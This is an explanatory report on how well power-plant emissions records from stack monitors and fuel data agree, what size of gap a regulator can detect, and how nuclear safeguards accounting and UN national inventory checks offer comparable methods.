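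The regulation also requires the operator to corroborate the measured figure by calculating the year's emissions from the same sources. Nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants is one of a few exceptions. The calculation does not have to meet any accuracy tier, so the operator can use default values. A calculation accurate to within 5 percent can expose a disconnected monitor or a flow reading that is off by 20 percent, but not a flow bias of 3 percent. Because the operator keeps both the fuel records and the stack readings, the comparison is better at finding faulty instruments than at finding dishonest operators.

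*Big Errors in Measuring Carbon Emissions from Power Plants* (Wilson, 2016), a blog post for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, described a discrepancy of 10 million tons between EPA's and EIA's figures for the US Southeast. For comparison, one very large coal unit in Tennessee emitted around 7 million tons a year. Wilson reported that EPA had said it did not cross-reference its power-plant data with EIA's.

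### Small national differences, large plant differences

Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, matched 2,900 power plants in two federal data sets for 2004. EIA calculated emissions from fuel at every plant. EPA's eGRID database used stack monitors at some plants and EIA's fuel data at others. The two national totals differed by 3.5 percent, but the figures for individual plants differed by 16.9 percent on average. Many of these differences cancelled out in the totals because EPA's figure was higher at some plants and lower at others.

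| Plants | Number | Average difference, ignoring direction | Average difference, EPA minus EIA | Difference in combined emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | 2,900 | 16.9% | +1.8% | +3.5% |
| Wood, waste and other unconventional fuels | 252 | 78.9% | −33.3% | +11.4% |
| Fossil fuel, stack monitors in EPA's data | 828 | 16.6% | +5.4% | +1.4% |
| Fossil fuel, stack monitors on some units | 285 | 24.4% | +21.7% | +9.9% |
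| Fossil fuel, fuel calculation in both data sets | 1,535 | 5.5% | +1.9% | +3.9% |

Only the plants with stack monitors provide a test of one measurement against another. At the 828 plants that relied entirely on monitors, the average difference was 16.6 percent, but their combined emissions differed by 1.4 percent. This is partly because positive and negative differences offset each other in the total. Plant size explains more, because a small plant counts as much as a large one in the average but adds little to the total. EPA's figures were 5.4 percent higher for the average plant and 1.4 percent higher for the combined emissions, so the two measurements must have agreed more closely at larger plants than at smaller ones.

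Bookkeeping alone can produce disagreement. For the 1,535 plants without stack monitors, both agencies started from the same fuel data, but their figures differed by 5.5 percent on average. Some of these plants sell steam or heat as well as electricity, and the agencies classified them differently. Leaving those plants out reduced the average difference to 1.9 percent at 898 plants. Ackerman and Sundquist warn against reading this as agreement between independent measurements, since there was only one measurement.

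Emissions from electricity alone are especially hard to determine at plants that also sell heat, because someone must decide how much of the fuel to assign to each product. Across all 493 fossil-fuelled plants of this type, the data sets differed by an average of 37.9 percent for emissions from electricity and 12.7 percent for emissions from the whole plant. An inspector should therefore compare whole-plant emissions where possible.

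Ackerman and Sundquist could not explain the large differences at plants with monitors on only some of their units. At about a fifth of these plants, EPA's figure was roughly double EIA's or more. An error in the flow measurement could hardly be that large, so it is more likely that the two figures covered different boilers.

### Quick's comparison of 210 coal plants

Quick avoided many of these problems by choosing his plants more narrowly. All 210 had stack monitors, got more than 99 percent of their fuel from coal in 2009 and sold no heat. He also dropped four plants whose electricity figures made no sense, including two that appeared to supply more power than they generated. The remaining plants produced more than two thirds of the country's coal-fired electricity.

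Quick calculated the fuel-based figure in the usual way, using the average heating value of each plant's deliveries and an emission factor that he worked out from the origin and quality of its coal. The stack monitors' totals for the year were on average 0.7 percent lower. For individual plants the difference varied by 10.8 percent either way (two standard deviations), a range that would normally include about 19 plants in 20. For the example power station, 10.8 percent is about 276,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

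This is still much closer agreement than in the earlier study. If the differences follow a normal distribution, as Quick found, a range of 10.8 percent corresponds to an average difference of about 4.3 percent, compared with 16.6 percent at Ackerman and Sundquist's monitored plants. The two studies cover different years and plants, so their results are not strictly comparable. But the closer agreement suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from small plants, heat sales and mismatched records, and that careful selection can remove it.

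Quick then asked which record was to blame for the rest. He estimated the errors in the fuel-based figure one by one:

| Source of error | Size | Falls as the number of shipments rises? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a coal delivery | ±0.25% | Yes |
| Taking a representative sample | ±1.0% on average | Yes |
| Measuring the heating value | ±1.0% on average | Yes |
| Emission factor | ±1.3% | No |
| Change in the stockpile | ±7.1% of the change | No |

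The stockpile figure combines the errors of two surveys, each accurate to about 5 percent. Stock changes typically accounted for about 5 percent of the coal a plant burned, so they contribute roughly 0.36 percent to the error in its emissions. A plant with 100 shipments a year has sampling and heating-value errors of 0.1 percent each, because both fall with the square root of the number of shipments. Combining all five errors gives about 1.4 percent, nearly all of it from the emission factor.

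Quick's results for the 210 plants ranged from 1.3 to 7.2 percent and averaged 1.6 percent. His formula gives 7.2 percent for a plant whose recorded deliveries covered almost none of its coal. Deliveries can go unrecorded if the coal passes through a terminal that does not report where it went.

Quick called these figures minimum errors because they leave out any bias he could not identify. They probably also understate the error from stockpiles. He applied the 7.1 percent to the change in the stockpile, but a survey error depends on the size of the whole heap. When the example power station's heap falls from 200,000 to 150,000 tonnes, his method gives an error of about 3,600 tonnes, but two surveys each accurate to 5 percent leave an error of 12,500 tonnes, or 1.2 percent of the coal burned. Correcting this raises the total error for a plant with 100 shipments from about 1.4 to 1.8 percent,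 still far below 10.8 percent.

Measuring the coal's carbon content directly would remove the largest source of error, the emission factor. Laboratories could use the samples they already take to measure heating value. Quick estimated that this would cost $200 for each of 23,300 shipments, or $4.7 million a year for the US plants in EIA's data, and would reduce the average error from 1.6 to 1.0 percent.

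### The dispute over which record was worse

Quick concluded that the fuel records were more accurate than the monitors. Besides the error estimates, his evidence was the spread of the two sets of figures, the slopes of lines fitted to them, and a pattern in the flow tests.

To compare plants of different sizes, Quick divided each plant's emissions by the electricity it generated. The averages were almost the same, at 2,062 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour from the monitors and 2,074 from the fuel records. The standard deviations were 178 and 137, respectively. Random error makes measurements more spread out, so he attributed the monitors' wider spread to measurement error. If he was right, the monitors had an error of about 11 percent at two standard deviations, which would account for the whole disagreement between the records.

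He also fitted straight lines to the data. The slope was 1.01 when he used the fuel-based rates to predict the monitored ones, and 0.60 when he did the reverse. Random error in the quantity used to predict flattens a fitted line (attenuation bias), so Quick took the lower slope as evidence of error in the monitors.

Kevin Gurney, then at Arizona State University, and two colleagues objected in a letter to the journal that more variation does not mean more error when nobody knows how much the true emissions vary. In their view, the flatter line would appear with any two sets of numbers if one were more spread out than the other. Quick replied that the differences between the records followed a normal distribution centred near zero, which he considered clear evidence of random error.

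Gurney's group was right about the slopes. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the two quantities multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The correlation here is 0.78, so the slopes must be 0.78 × 178/137 = 1.01 and 0.78 × 137/178 = 0.60. The lines therefore add no information beyond the spreads.

The spreads are better evidence, but using them assumes that each record equals the true value plus an unrelated error. A fuel record that smooths out real differences would break that assumption. For example, if EIA had assumed that every plant burned the same average coal, its figures would vary too little and still be wrong. Quick used heating values and emission factors specific to each plant, so heavy smoothing is less likely but still possible.

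The critics also objected to dividing emissions by electricity output, because the output figures came from the same EPA data set as the monitored emissions. Quick got the same results with EIA's electricity figures, which largely answers this objection. The critics suggested comparing the logarithms of total emissions instead. That would have been a weak test, because differences in plant size are much larger than the measurement errors, and taking logarithms doesn't remove the differences in size.

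Their criticism of the error estimates is harder to dismiss. They said no independent data showed whether plants achieved the accuracies Quick listed. His figure for weighing is a calibration tolerance, and his source for stockpiles reported only what people thought the error was. In a second reply, in 2015, Quick tried much larger errors of 5 percent for weighing a shipment and 15 percent for a stock survey. The average minimum error of the fuel-based figure rose only to 2.7 percent. After rounding that up to 3 percent, he calculated a monitor error of 10.4 percent, down from 10.6 percent.

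This calculation subtracts the square of the assumed fuel error from the square of the total disagreement, so it can't prove that the fuel error is small. But it shows how large that error would have to be to reverse Quick's conclusion. If the two errors are independent and equally large, each must be 10.8 percent divided by the square root of two, or 7.6 percent. The fuel records were less accurate than the monitors only if their typical error exceeded 7.6 percent, almost five times Quick's average estimate. Ordinary weighing or sampling errors would not be enough to cause this, so many plants would need to have misreported their coal use or stocks.

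Gurney's group said that repeated measurements at the same plant might persuade them. Nobody can measure the same year's emissions repeatedly, so Quick compared plants that had one monitoring system with plants that had several, using 173 plants in total. Random errors in several monitors should partly cancel, and the fuel and monitor records did agree better at the plants with more than one. This supports Quick, though a plant with several monitors probably has more boilers and takes more coal deliveries, so its fuel errors may cancel better too.

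One of Quick's arguments in the second reply was mistaken. His critics had suggested that the monitors might be perfect and the fuel records randomly wrong. Quick put the probability of this below 0.1 percent, because the two records were correlated and a statistical test gave less than a 0.1 percent chance of such a correlation arising by accident. But that test only rules out the records being unrelated, and a fuel record that followed the true emissions imprecisely would still be correlated with a perfect monitor.

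The best evidence against the monitors is that, at 112 plants that each used only one type of flow test, the difference between the monitor and fuel records depended on the type. Plants that used Method 2 reported significantly more carbon dioxide than their fuel implied, as expected from that method's known bias. Plants that used two of the newer variants reported significantly less. There is no obvious reason why errors in coal records would vary with the type of flow test. However, Quick estimated that flow-test bias explained less than half of the monitors' extra spread, and he did not identify what caused the rest.

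The monitors were therefore probably the larger source of error at these coal plants, but the size of their error is uncertain. The normal distribution also doesn't imply that the error at any one plant averages out over time. If half the monitors always read 5 percent high and the other half always read 5 percent low, the average difference across plants would still be zero. In a small example from Wilson's blog post, EPA's figure was lower than the fuel-based one every year from 2011 to 2014 at one generating unit, and higher every year at another.

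### Wider comparisons and their causes

Gurney, Huang and Coltin published their own comparison in 2016. ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016) reports that the median difference across US facilities was less than 3 percent. Monthly differences were plus or minus 13 percent at a fifth of the plants and plus or minus 6 percent at half. Monthly fuel figures are harder to get right than annual ones because a late stock survey can shift recorded coal use from one month to the next.

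The study also tested whether the data were good enough for the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule that would have given each state an emissions target but never took effect. In a third of the states, the two records differed by more than 10 percent of the reduction the rule required. If a state must cut its emissions by 20 percent, a difference of only 2 percent between the records equals a tenth of the cut. Gurney thought better calibration, good instruments and more openness from power companies could fix the problem.

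In *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants*, Quick and Marland (2019) tried to correct the errors as well as measure them, using 1,065 plants that had each emitted more than 25,000 tons in 2013. In the fuel records, they corrected the emission factors and allowed for biomass and the chemicals that plants use to clean their exhaust. In the monitor records, they added emissions from boilers missing from EPA's data. These corrections brought the records closer together, but random error remained.

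Quick and Marland left the systematic errors uncorrected at about 11 percent of the plants, or nearly 120, because they could not correct them objectively. The two figures for these plants sometimes differed by more than 20 percent. The causes included missing units, confused plant identities, measurements that covered different periods and apparent reporting mistakes.

The main causes in these studies affect the comparison in different ways:

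| Cause | Effect on the comparison | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biased flow test | Monitor too high or too low, depending on the method | Repeat the test with a better method |
| Boiler missing from one record | Large gap in either direction | List every boiler and stack on the site |
| Mismatched plant or unit identities | Gap of any size | Match names, locations and equipment |
| Biomass counted in only one record | The record that includes it is higher | Ask for wood and waste use separately |
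| Limestone or similar sorbent in the exhaust treatment | Fuel-based figure slightly too low | Add the carbon in the sorbent |
| Carbon left in the ash | Fuel-based figure slightly too high | Analyse the ash |

Missing and mismatched units are common because EPA and EIA define "unit" differently. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *EPA Hourly Continuous Emission Monitoring System (CEMS)*, a unit in EPA's data is a boiler or gas turbine with its stack, whereas in EIA's data it is usually an electricity generator. If two boilers supply steam to one generator and an analyst matches the generator to only one of them, the monitored emissions will look about half as large as the fuel-based ones. EPA's *Power Sector Data* provides a table that links the two agencies' ID numbers.

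Emissions totals can differ because they count biomass differently. In the 2004 data, EPA's database counted carbon dioxide from burning wood as zero, on the reasoning that the wood would have released it anyway as it decayed. It also removed 70 percent of the emissions from solid waste. EIA apparently made neither deduction. An ordinary stack monitor measures carbon dioxide from wood and coal together, so it can't show how much came from each.

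Sorbents produce carbon dioxide that is missing from the coal records. Limestone, for instance, absorbs sulphur dioxide and gives off one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule it captures. Suppose a tonne of coal contains 2 percent sulphur, 95 percent of which leaves the boiler as gas, and a scrubber captures 90 percent of that gas. The limestone releases about 24 kg of carbon dioxide, 1 percent of what the coal itself emits. Quick estimated that ignoring sorbents lowered the fuel-based figures by 0.4 percent on average and by 3.2 percent at most. Ignoring unburned carbon raised them by 0.3 to 4.4 percent. An inspector can estimate both effects from limestone purchase records and ash tests, so neither should remain in the residual.

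### No plant-level comparison since 2020

No published study appears to compare stack monitors with fuel records plant by plant on data from 2020 or later. EIA and EPA's *EIA-EPA CO2 Emissions Harmonization* (2025) examines why the two agencies' national figures for 2022 differ, but it does so by economic sector.

Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, used both American records for 2019 to 2021. They merged the two and kept EPA's figure wherever they overlapped, so the study provides no new evidence of how well the records agree. They used the merged data to test estimates by Climate Trace, a coalition that tracks emissions worldwide. For 65 plants in 2019, Climate Trace had applied machine learning to satellite images of water vapour plumes. Its estimates were 1.1 percent lower than the merged figures on average, but the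 differences had a standard deviation of 46.4 percent, and only 28 estimates were within 20 percent of the merged figure. Satellite estimates this imprecise can't show whether a stack monitor or a coal record is off by 5 percent.

In 2022 the developers of an electricity data project wrote on GitHub that the two sources were not always consistent and that they trusted the monitors for the time being. They were considering whether to scale the hourly monitor readings to match EIA's monthly fuel totals. Quick had proposed a similar adjustment using annual totals. If the monitors recorded 2.69 million tonnes at the example power station and the fuel records gave 2.56 million, an analyst would reduce each hourly figure by about 5 percent. Scaling keeps the hourly detail and removes a steady flow bias, but the adjusted readings can no longer be used to check the fuel records.

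The older results may also apply to a shrinking share of American power stations, because they come mainly from coal plants and gas has since replaced much of the country's coal-fired generation. EPA lets gas-fired units calculate their carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn, and few large ones measure it in the stack. For units that calculate it, EPA's and EIA's figures may both depend on the same gas meter, in which case an error in the meter would appear in both.

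## How large a misstatement must be before a comparison shows it

Two records of a plant's emissions rarely agree exactly, even when the plant reports honestly, because each contains measurement error. A regulator comparing them must decide how large a gap to investigate. It will spend most of its time on honest plants if it investigates every small gap, but will miss most misreporting if it investigates only very large ones. Statisticians make this choice with a test in which they assume the plant is honest and calculate how often measurement error alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

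### The error of a difference

The gap between two records usually has a larger error than either record, because both contribute to it. The errors do not simply add up, since two records that are both too high partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors are unrelated, they combine as in the stockpile example, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

standard deviation of the gap = √(error of first record² + error of second record²)

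If errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of the gaps at honest plants lie within one standard deviation of the average. For the 210 coal plants in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, the standard deviation was 5.4 percent. Quick estimated that the fuel records contributed an error of about 0.8 percent and the stack monitors 5.3 percent. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so perfect fuel records would reduce the 5.4 percent only to 5.3, whereas halving the monitors' error would reduce it to 2.8. Errors in a power-meter test of AI training would combine in the same way.

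Treating two records as independent overstates the expected gap between them when they share an error. Suppose each record has its own error of 3 percent, and both also inherit a 4 percent error from the same weighbridge. Each record is then uncertain by 5 percent, but the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 4.2 percent, because the weighbridge error cancels in the subtraction. An inspector who assumed the records were independent would expect 7.1 percent, and might take the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy.

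### From a gap to an alarm

The regulator first chooses how often it is willing to suspect an honest plant. Suppose it looks only for understatement and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is:

1.645 × 5.4% = 8.9%

For the power station in the earlier examples, which emits 2.56 million tonnes a year, that is 227,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

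An operator that understates by exactly 8.9 percent has an even chance of escaping, because measurement error will push the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. For the test to catch the operator four times in five, the understatement has to exceed the threshold by another 0.842 standard deviations:

(1.645 + 0.842) × 5.4% = 13.4%

The table gives the chance of an alarm for understatements of other sizes and for a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which raises the threshold to 12.6 percent.

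| Understatement | Tonnes at the example plant | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 26,000 | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 128,000 | 24% | 8% |
| 10% | 256,000 | 58% | 32% |
| 13.4% | 343,000 | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 512,000 | 98% | 92% |

If all 210 plants reported honestly, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about ten of them, and a test with a 1 percent rate would flag about two. An alarm is therefore weak evidence against any one plant. Suppose ten of the 210 understate by 13.4 percent and the rest report honestly. The 5 percent test would flag about eight of those ten and about ten of the other 200, so more than half of the flagged plants would have reported honestly.

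These figures also assume that the gap has a standard deviation of 5.4 percent at every plant. At the plant with the worst fuel records in Quick's study, the standard deviation would be about 6.4 percent, and the 8.9 percent threshold would produce false alarms 8 percent of the time. No one knows whether all 210 operators were honest in 2009. If some misreported, the 5.4 percent includes the effect of their misreporting, and the true measurement error is smaller.

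### Averaging over many plants

When a regulator tests whether a whole industry understates its emissions, the random errors at different plants largely cancel, and the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of plants. For 210 plants, this error is 5.4 percent divided by 14.5, or 0.37 percent, which gives a threshold of 0.61 percent. If every plant understated its emissions by 1 percent, the test would detect it about 85 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent at a single plant.

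That holds only if neither record is biased. Quick's records differed by 0.7 percent on average, with the monitors lower. This exceeds the threshold, so a regulator testing the monitored figures would have suspected the whole industry of understating its emissions. Random error alone would produce such a gap only about 3 percent of the time, but it could have innocent causes, such as the unburned carbon that Quick's fuel-based figures ignored. A bias in the other direction would hide misreporting. If monitors normally read 0.7 percent above the fuel records, a uniform 1 percent understatement would leave a gap of only 0.3 percent, and the test would detect it about a fifth of the time.

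The regulator could subtract the usual offset before testing, but it would need to have measured that offset when the reports were honest. If the industry had understated by 1 percent for years, the offset would include that understatement, and subtracting it would hide the understatement from the test. The average also can't show which plants are understating, since 21 plants that each understate by 10 percent shift it as much as 210 plants that each understate by 1 percent.

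### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have developed this theory furthest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, much of the material is liquid or powder, so inspectors can't simply count it. The operator periodically measures everything on site and calculates the material unaccounted for:

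material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This is the same calculation as for the coal yard, but the plant burns nothing, so the result should be zero apart from measurement error. The IAEA safeguards glossary treats a non-zero result as normal for liquids and powders. For items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, a non-zero result points to a mistake or something more serious.

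Inspectors compare the result with its standard deviation, which combines the errors of all four terms. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 standard deviations. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The standard deviation must therefore be no more than 2.4 kg. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, so one annual balance can meet the goal only if the plant handles less than about 240 kg a year.

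Commercial plants handle far more. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. With a 1 percent error and one balance a year, the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 times the 8 kg goal.

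Rokkasho was still unfinished in May 2026, after 27 postponements, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Its owner plans to start on a smaller scale. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives 0.6 tonnes of plutonium for the first half-year of operation and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. With the same 1 percent error, the smallest detectable losses would be about 20 kg for that half-year and 105 kg for a year at the 2030 rate.

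The 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, and better measurement would help, though perhaps not enough. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 0.5 percent. That error is a standard deviation of 4 kg, so a yearly test would detect the gradual loss of 8 kg only about 64 percent of the time. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, but Burr and colleagues note that the chance of these detecting a diversion is difficult to quantify.

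Small percentage errors matter less in emissions reporting than in nuclear inspection. One percent of Rokkasho's planned plutonium in 2030 is 32 kg, enough for several bombs. One percent of the example power station's emissions is worth about €2 million in allowances at €80 each, a loss that a trading system can withstand.

The nuclear work also shows that thresholds based on little data can cause too many false alarms. Burr and colleagues considered an inspector who estimates the usual error from three past inspections with ten measurements each. If random error and the errors specific to each inspection are equally large, a threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations has only a 38 percent chance of keeping false alarms at or below 5 percent. To be 99 percent sure of staying within that limit, the inspector needs a threshold of 2.94 estimated standard deviations. A regulator that had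 estimated its 5.4 percent standard deviation from so small a sample would have to raise its threshold from 8.9 to about 16 percent.

### What repeated years can and cannot reveal

Repeating a comparison reduces random error but not constant error. The next table assumes that an operator understates by the same percentage every year and that the regulator averages the gaps. It shows the smallest understatement that the test would detect four times in five. The middle column assumes random and constant errors of 3.8 percent each.

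| Years averaged | All error random | Random and constant error equal | All error constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 10.0% | 13.4% |

Quick compared a single year, so his data can't show which column is closest to the truth. Some of the error is probably constant, because a biased flow test will give a similar error each time a plant uses it.

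Bonner and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors at a nuclear plant that closes its balance every month. Each month, the plant lost material equal to 0.3 of that month's standard deviation. If the monthly errors were unrelated, the best possible test would detect this pattern of losses about 27 percent of the time over a year. In the simulation's main case, it detected the losses 82 percent of the time, because errors in measuring the large stock tended to cancel. An overestimate of one month's closing stock is also an overestimate of the next month's opening stock. Errors in surveying a coal heap also cancel this way from one year to the next.

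When the simulated plant held a tenth as much stock, persistent errors in measuring receipts and shipments mattered more, and detection fell to 15 percent. When the plant kept its large stock but the persistent errors doubled, detection fell to 11 percent. Sudden losses were much easier to find. If the plant lost three standard deviations of material in one month, the best possible test detected the loss at least 98 percent of the time in all three cases. That test knows the pattern of the loss in advance, so real inspectors would do worse.

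Comparing a plant with its own past can remove a constant bias. If the gap between its two records was 2 percent for years and then rises to 12 percent, a monitor that has always been slightly wrong can't explain the change. The operator may have started to cheat or installed a new monitor. This comparison can't expose an operator that has understated its emissions by the same percentage from the start.

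### Staying below the threshold

Someone who knows the threshold can choose a misstatement that will probably go undetected. The IAEA calls one version of this "diversion into MUF", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The operator removes some nuclear material, lets the accounts show the shortfall, and hopes that inspectors will blame measurement error. The operator can also overstate how much material went into waste, which shrinks the shortfall to any size it chooses unless inspectors check the waste.

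A power station's operator may find it even easier to hide a misstatement, because it can often see both records before it reports. Suppose the regulator checks a fuel-based report against the stack monitor, and the true fuel figure is 3 percent above the monitor's. The operator can take nearly 12 percent off its report before it falls 8.9 percent below the monitor's figure. The detection rates in the first table do not apply to this operator, because it knows the gap before it reports. Keeping the threshold secret would offer little protection in the United States, where anyone can download both sets of records and calculate the usual spread.

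Underreporting would be much riskier if the operator couldn't see the comparison record in advance, as with a railway's own coal weights. Averaging over several years also makes underreporting easier to detect. A plant that reports 8 percent too little every year stays under the annual threshold, but the threshold for a ten-year average is 2.8 percent if all the error in the comparison is random and 6.6 percent if half of its variance is constant from year to year. The plant would stay under the ten-year threshold only if nearly all the error were constant.

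Burr and colleagues point out that a facility diverting nuclear material for a bomb can lower its risk of detection by taking half of the 8 kg in one year and half in the next, but it then has to wait longer for the full amount. Spreading a misstatement over several years is less of a drawback for an operator that understates its emissions, because it saves money every year.

### Whether the check still deters large fraud

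A test that usually misses a 5 percent understatement may still deter a 20 percent one, which it would flag 98 times in 100. How much it deters depends on the penalty and on what happens after the test flags an understatement.

Suppose the regulator can prove every real case that the test flags, and a guilty operator must buy the missing allowances and pay a fine equal to their value. Cheating is then profitable on average if the chance of an alarm is below 50 percent, which is true of any understatement below 8.9 percent. The most profitable understatement for the example power station is about 5 percent, which would save €10 million a year if undetected and about €5 million on average after accounting for the chance of being caught and fined. Tripling the fine would make any understatement above 5.2 percent unprofitable. But if investigators could prove only half of the flagged cases, the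 original fine would not make even a very large fraud unprofitable on average, so the check deters large fraud only if the regulator can follow an alarm with evidence.

Nuclear plants have had trouble with this step. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Powder stuck inside the equipment was a plausible explanation, but measurements taken from outside the equipment were uncertain by about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out a loss of 8 kg. Lyman reports that the operator resisted opening the equipment until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

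Accounting has also found a large loss that other systems missed. Inside the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the material accounts, eight months after the leak began. That would be far too late to stop someone from building a bomb, but soon enough to correct an annual emissions report.

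Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve their chance of detecting theft. The argument is stronger for emissions, because asking a power station for its invoices and stock surveys costs far less than dismantling a plutonium factory. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the threshold would drop to 4.5 percent, and the test would detect a 9.1 percent understatement four times in five. The regulator would have to question about 42 of 210 honest plants.

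## Checking national totals against energy statistics

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the Paris Agreement, each country submits a national inventory, an estimate of the greenhouse gases it released and absorbed. Statisticians can calculate the carbon dioxide from burning fuel in two ways. The sectoral approach adds up the fuel burned by power stations, factories, vehicles and homes. The reference approach starts with the fuel that entered the economy, regardless of who burned it. If the records are complete, the two totals should be close. According to the GHG Institute, this comparison was the only explicit verification exercise that the UN's older reporting rules required.

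### From crude oil imports to carbon dioxide

The reference approach begins with each fuel's apparent consumption. UNFCCC (2023), a training course for the experts who review inventories, gives the formula:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change

International bunkers are fuel for ships and aircraft travelling between countries. Inventories list this fuel separately and leave it out of national totals. Production covers coal from mines and oil and gas from wells. It excludes petrol and diesel from domestic refineries because their carbon was already counted as crude oil.

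The analyst converts each quantity into carbon as for a single plant, using the fuel's heating value and carbon content, then subtracts carbon that the country did not use as fuel. This includes feedstocks, such as natural gas for making chemicals; reductants, such as the coke that removes oxygen from iron ore; and products such as bitumen and lubricants. Some of this carbon stays in the products, and the inventory counts the rest under other headings, usually industrial processes. Finally, the analyst multiplies the remaining carbon by the share oxidised and by 44/12 to get carbon dioxide. The UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* notes that the simplest emission factors assume all the carbon oxidises.

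The table works through an invented country that imports all its oil, using the IPCC's default heating values and carbon contents.

| Flow | Million tonnes of oil or product | Carbon, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil imported | 10.0 | +8.46 |
| Crude oil added to stocks | 0.2 | −0.17 |
| Diesel exported | 1.0 | −0.87 |
| Jet fuel for international flights | 0.5 | −0.43 |
| Bitumen for roads | 0.4 | −0.35 |
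| Carbon left to burn | | 6.64 |

The remaining carbon would produce 24.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That figure includes any oil the refinery burned to run itself, but the calculation can't show how much. Forgetting to subtract the bitumen would give 25.6 million tonnes, about 5 percent too much.

The sectoral approach needs far more data than the reference approach, because it requires knowing how much fuel each group of users burned. But it shows where the emissions came from and allows different emission factors for different industries. Under the UN rules, countries use the sectoral estimate in the national total and the reference approach only as a check.

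### When a country has to explain the gap

Reviewers express the gap as a percentage of the sectoral estimate:

difference = (reference estimate − sectoral estimate) ÷ sectoral estimate

Under the current UN reporting tables, a country is expected to investigate and explain a difference of more than 5 percent. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines describe a gap of 5 percent or less as typical. An earlier version of the tables set the threshold at 2 percent, according to GHG Institute's *CRF Tables*. The rules say a country "should" make the comparison, which is weaker than the "shall" they use for strict duties.

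The UNFCCC course tells reviewers to examine each type of fuel separately, because a single fuel can cause most of the gap. They compare energy use as well as carbon dioxide, and check that the country used the same heating values and carbon contents in both approaches. If the country captures carbon dioxide, they compare the estimates without subtracting the captured gas, because the reference approach has no step for capture.

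The direction of the gap can suggest its cause. If the reference estimate is higher, the sectoral data may leave out some of the fuel burned. If the sectoral estimate is higher, the country may have failed to record some imports or counted some fuel use twice.

In one of the course's examples, the reference approach showed 21 percent more solid fuel, 21 percent more liquid fuel and 5 percent more gas than the sectoral approach. The country confirmed that its energy balance, the national table of fuel supply and use, lacked data from some enterprises. This omission could have made the reported emissions too low. The reviewers recommended that the country collect the missing data and estimate whatever it could not collect.

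Another example has large differences in almost every year from 1990 to 2019, at times around 50 percent. By plotting each fuel separately, the reviewer can trace the differences to liquid fuels but can't tell what causes them. In a third example, the country attributes its gap to feedstocks, claiming that the reference approach ignores them. The reviewer rejects this explanation because that approach already subtracts feedstocks.

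Reviewers can question a country and publish recommendations, but the handbook requires them to be "non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty. A country can therefore leave a gap unexplained for years. In one exercise in the course, a country still had not explained a gap after an earlier review asked it to.

### New Zealand and Ukraine in 2004

New Zealand's inventory for 2004 shows why reviewers look beyond the total. GHG Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand (Example)* puts the sectoral estimate of carbon dioxide only 1.4 percent below the reference estimate. The first two columns of figures below come from that review, and the last is calculated from them, as explained after the table.

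| Fuel | Difference in energy | Difference in carbon dioxide | Share of supply that feedstock would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | +9.9% | +0.9% | 8% |
| Solid | +25.9% | −4.4% | 24% |
| Gaseous | +35.8% | +7.4% | 21% |

The totals agree closely partly because the differences for coal and gas have opposite signs and offset each other. The total would have passed even the older 2 percent threshold, although the carbon dioxide figures for gas differed by 7.4 percent.

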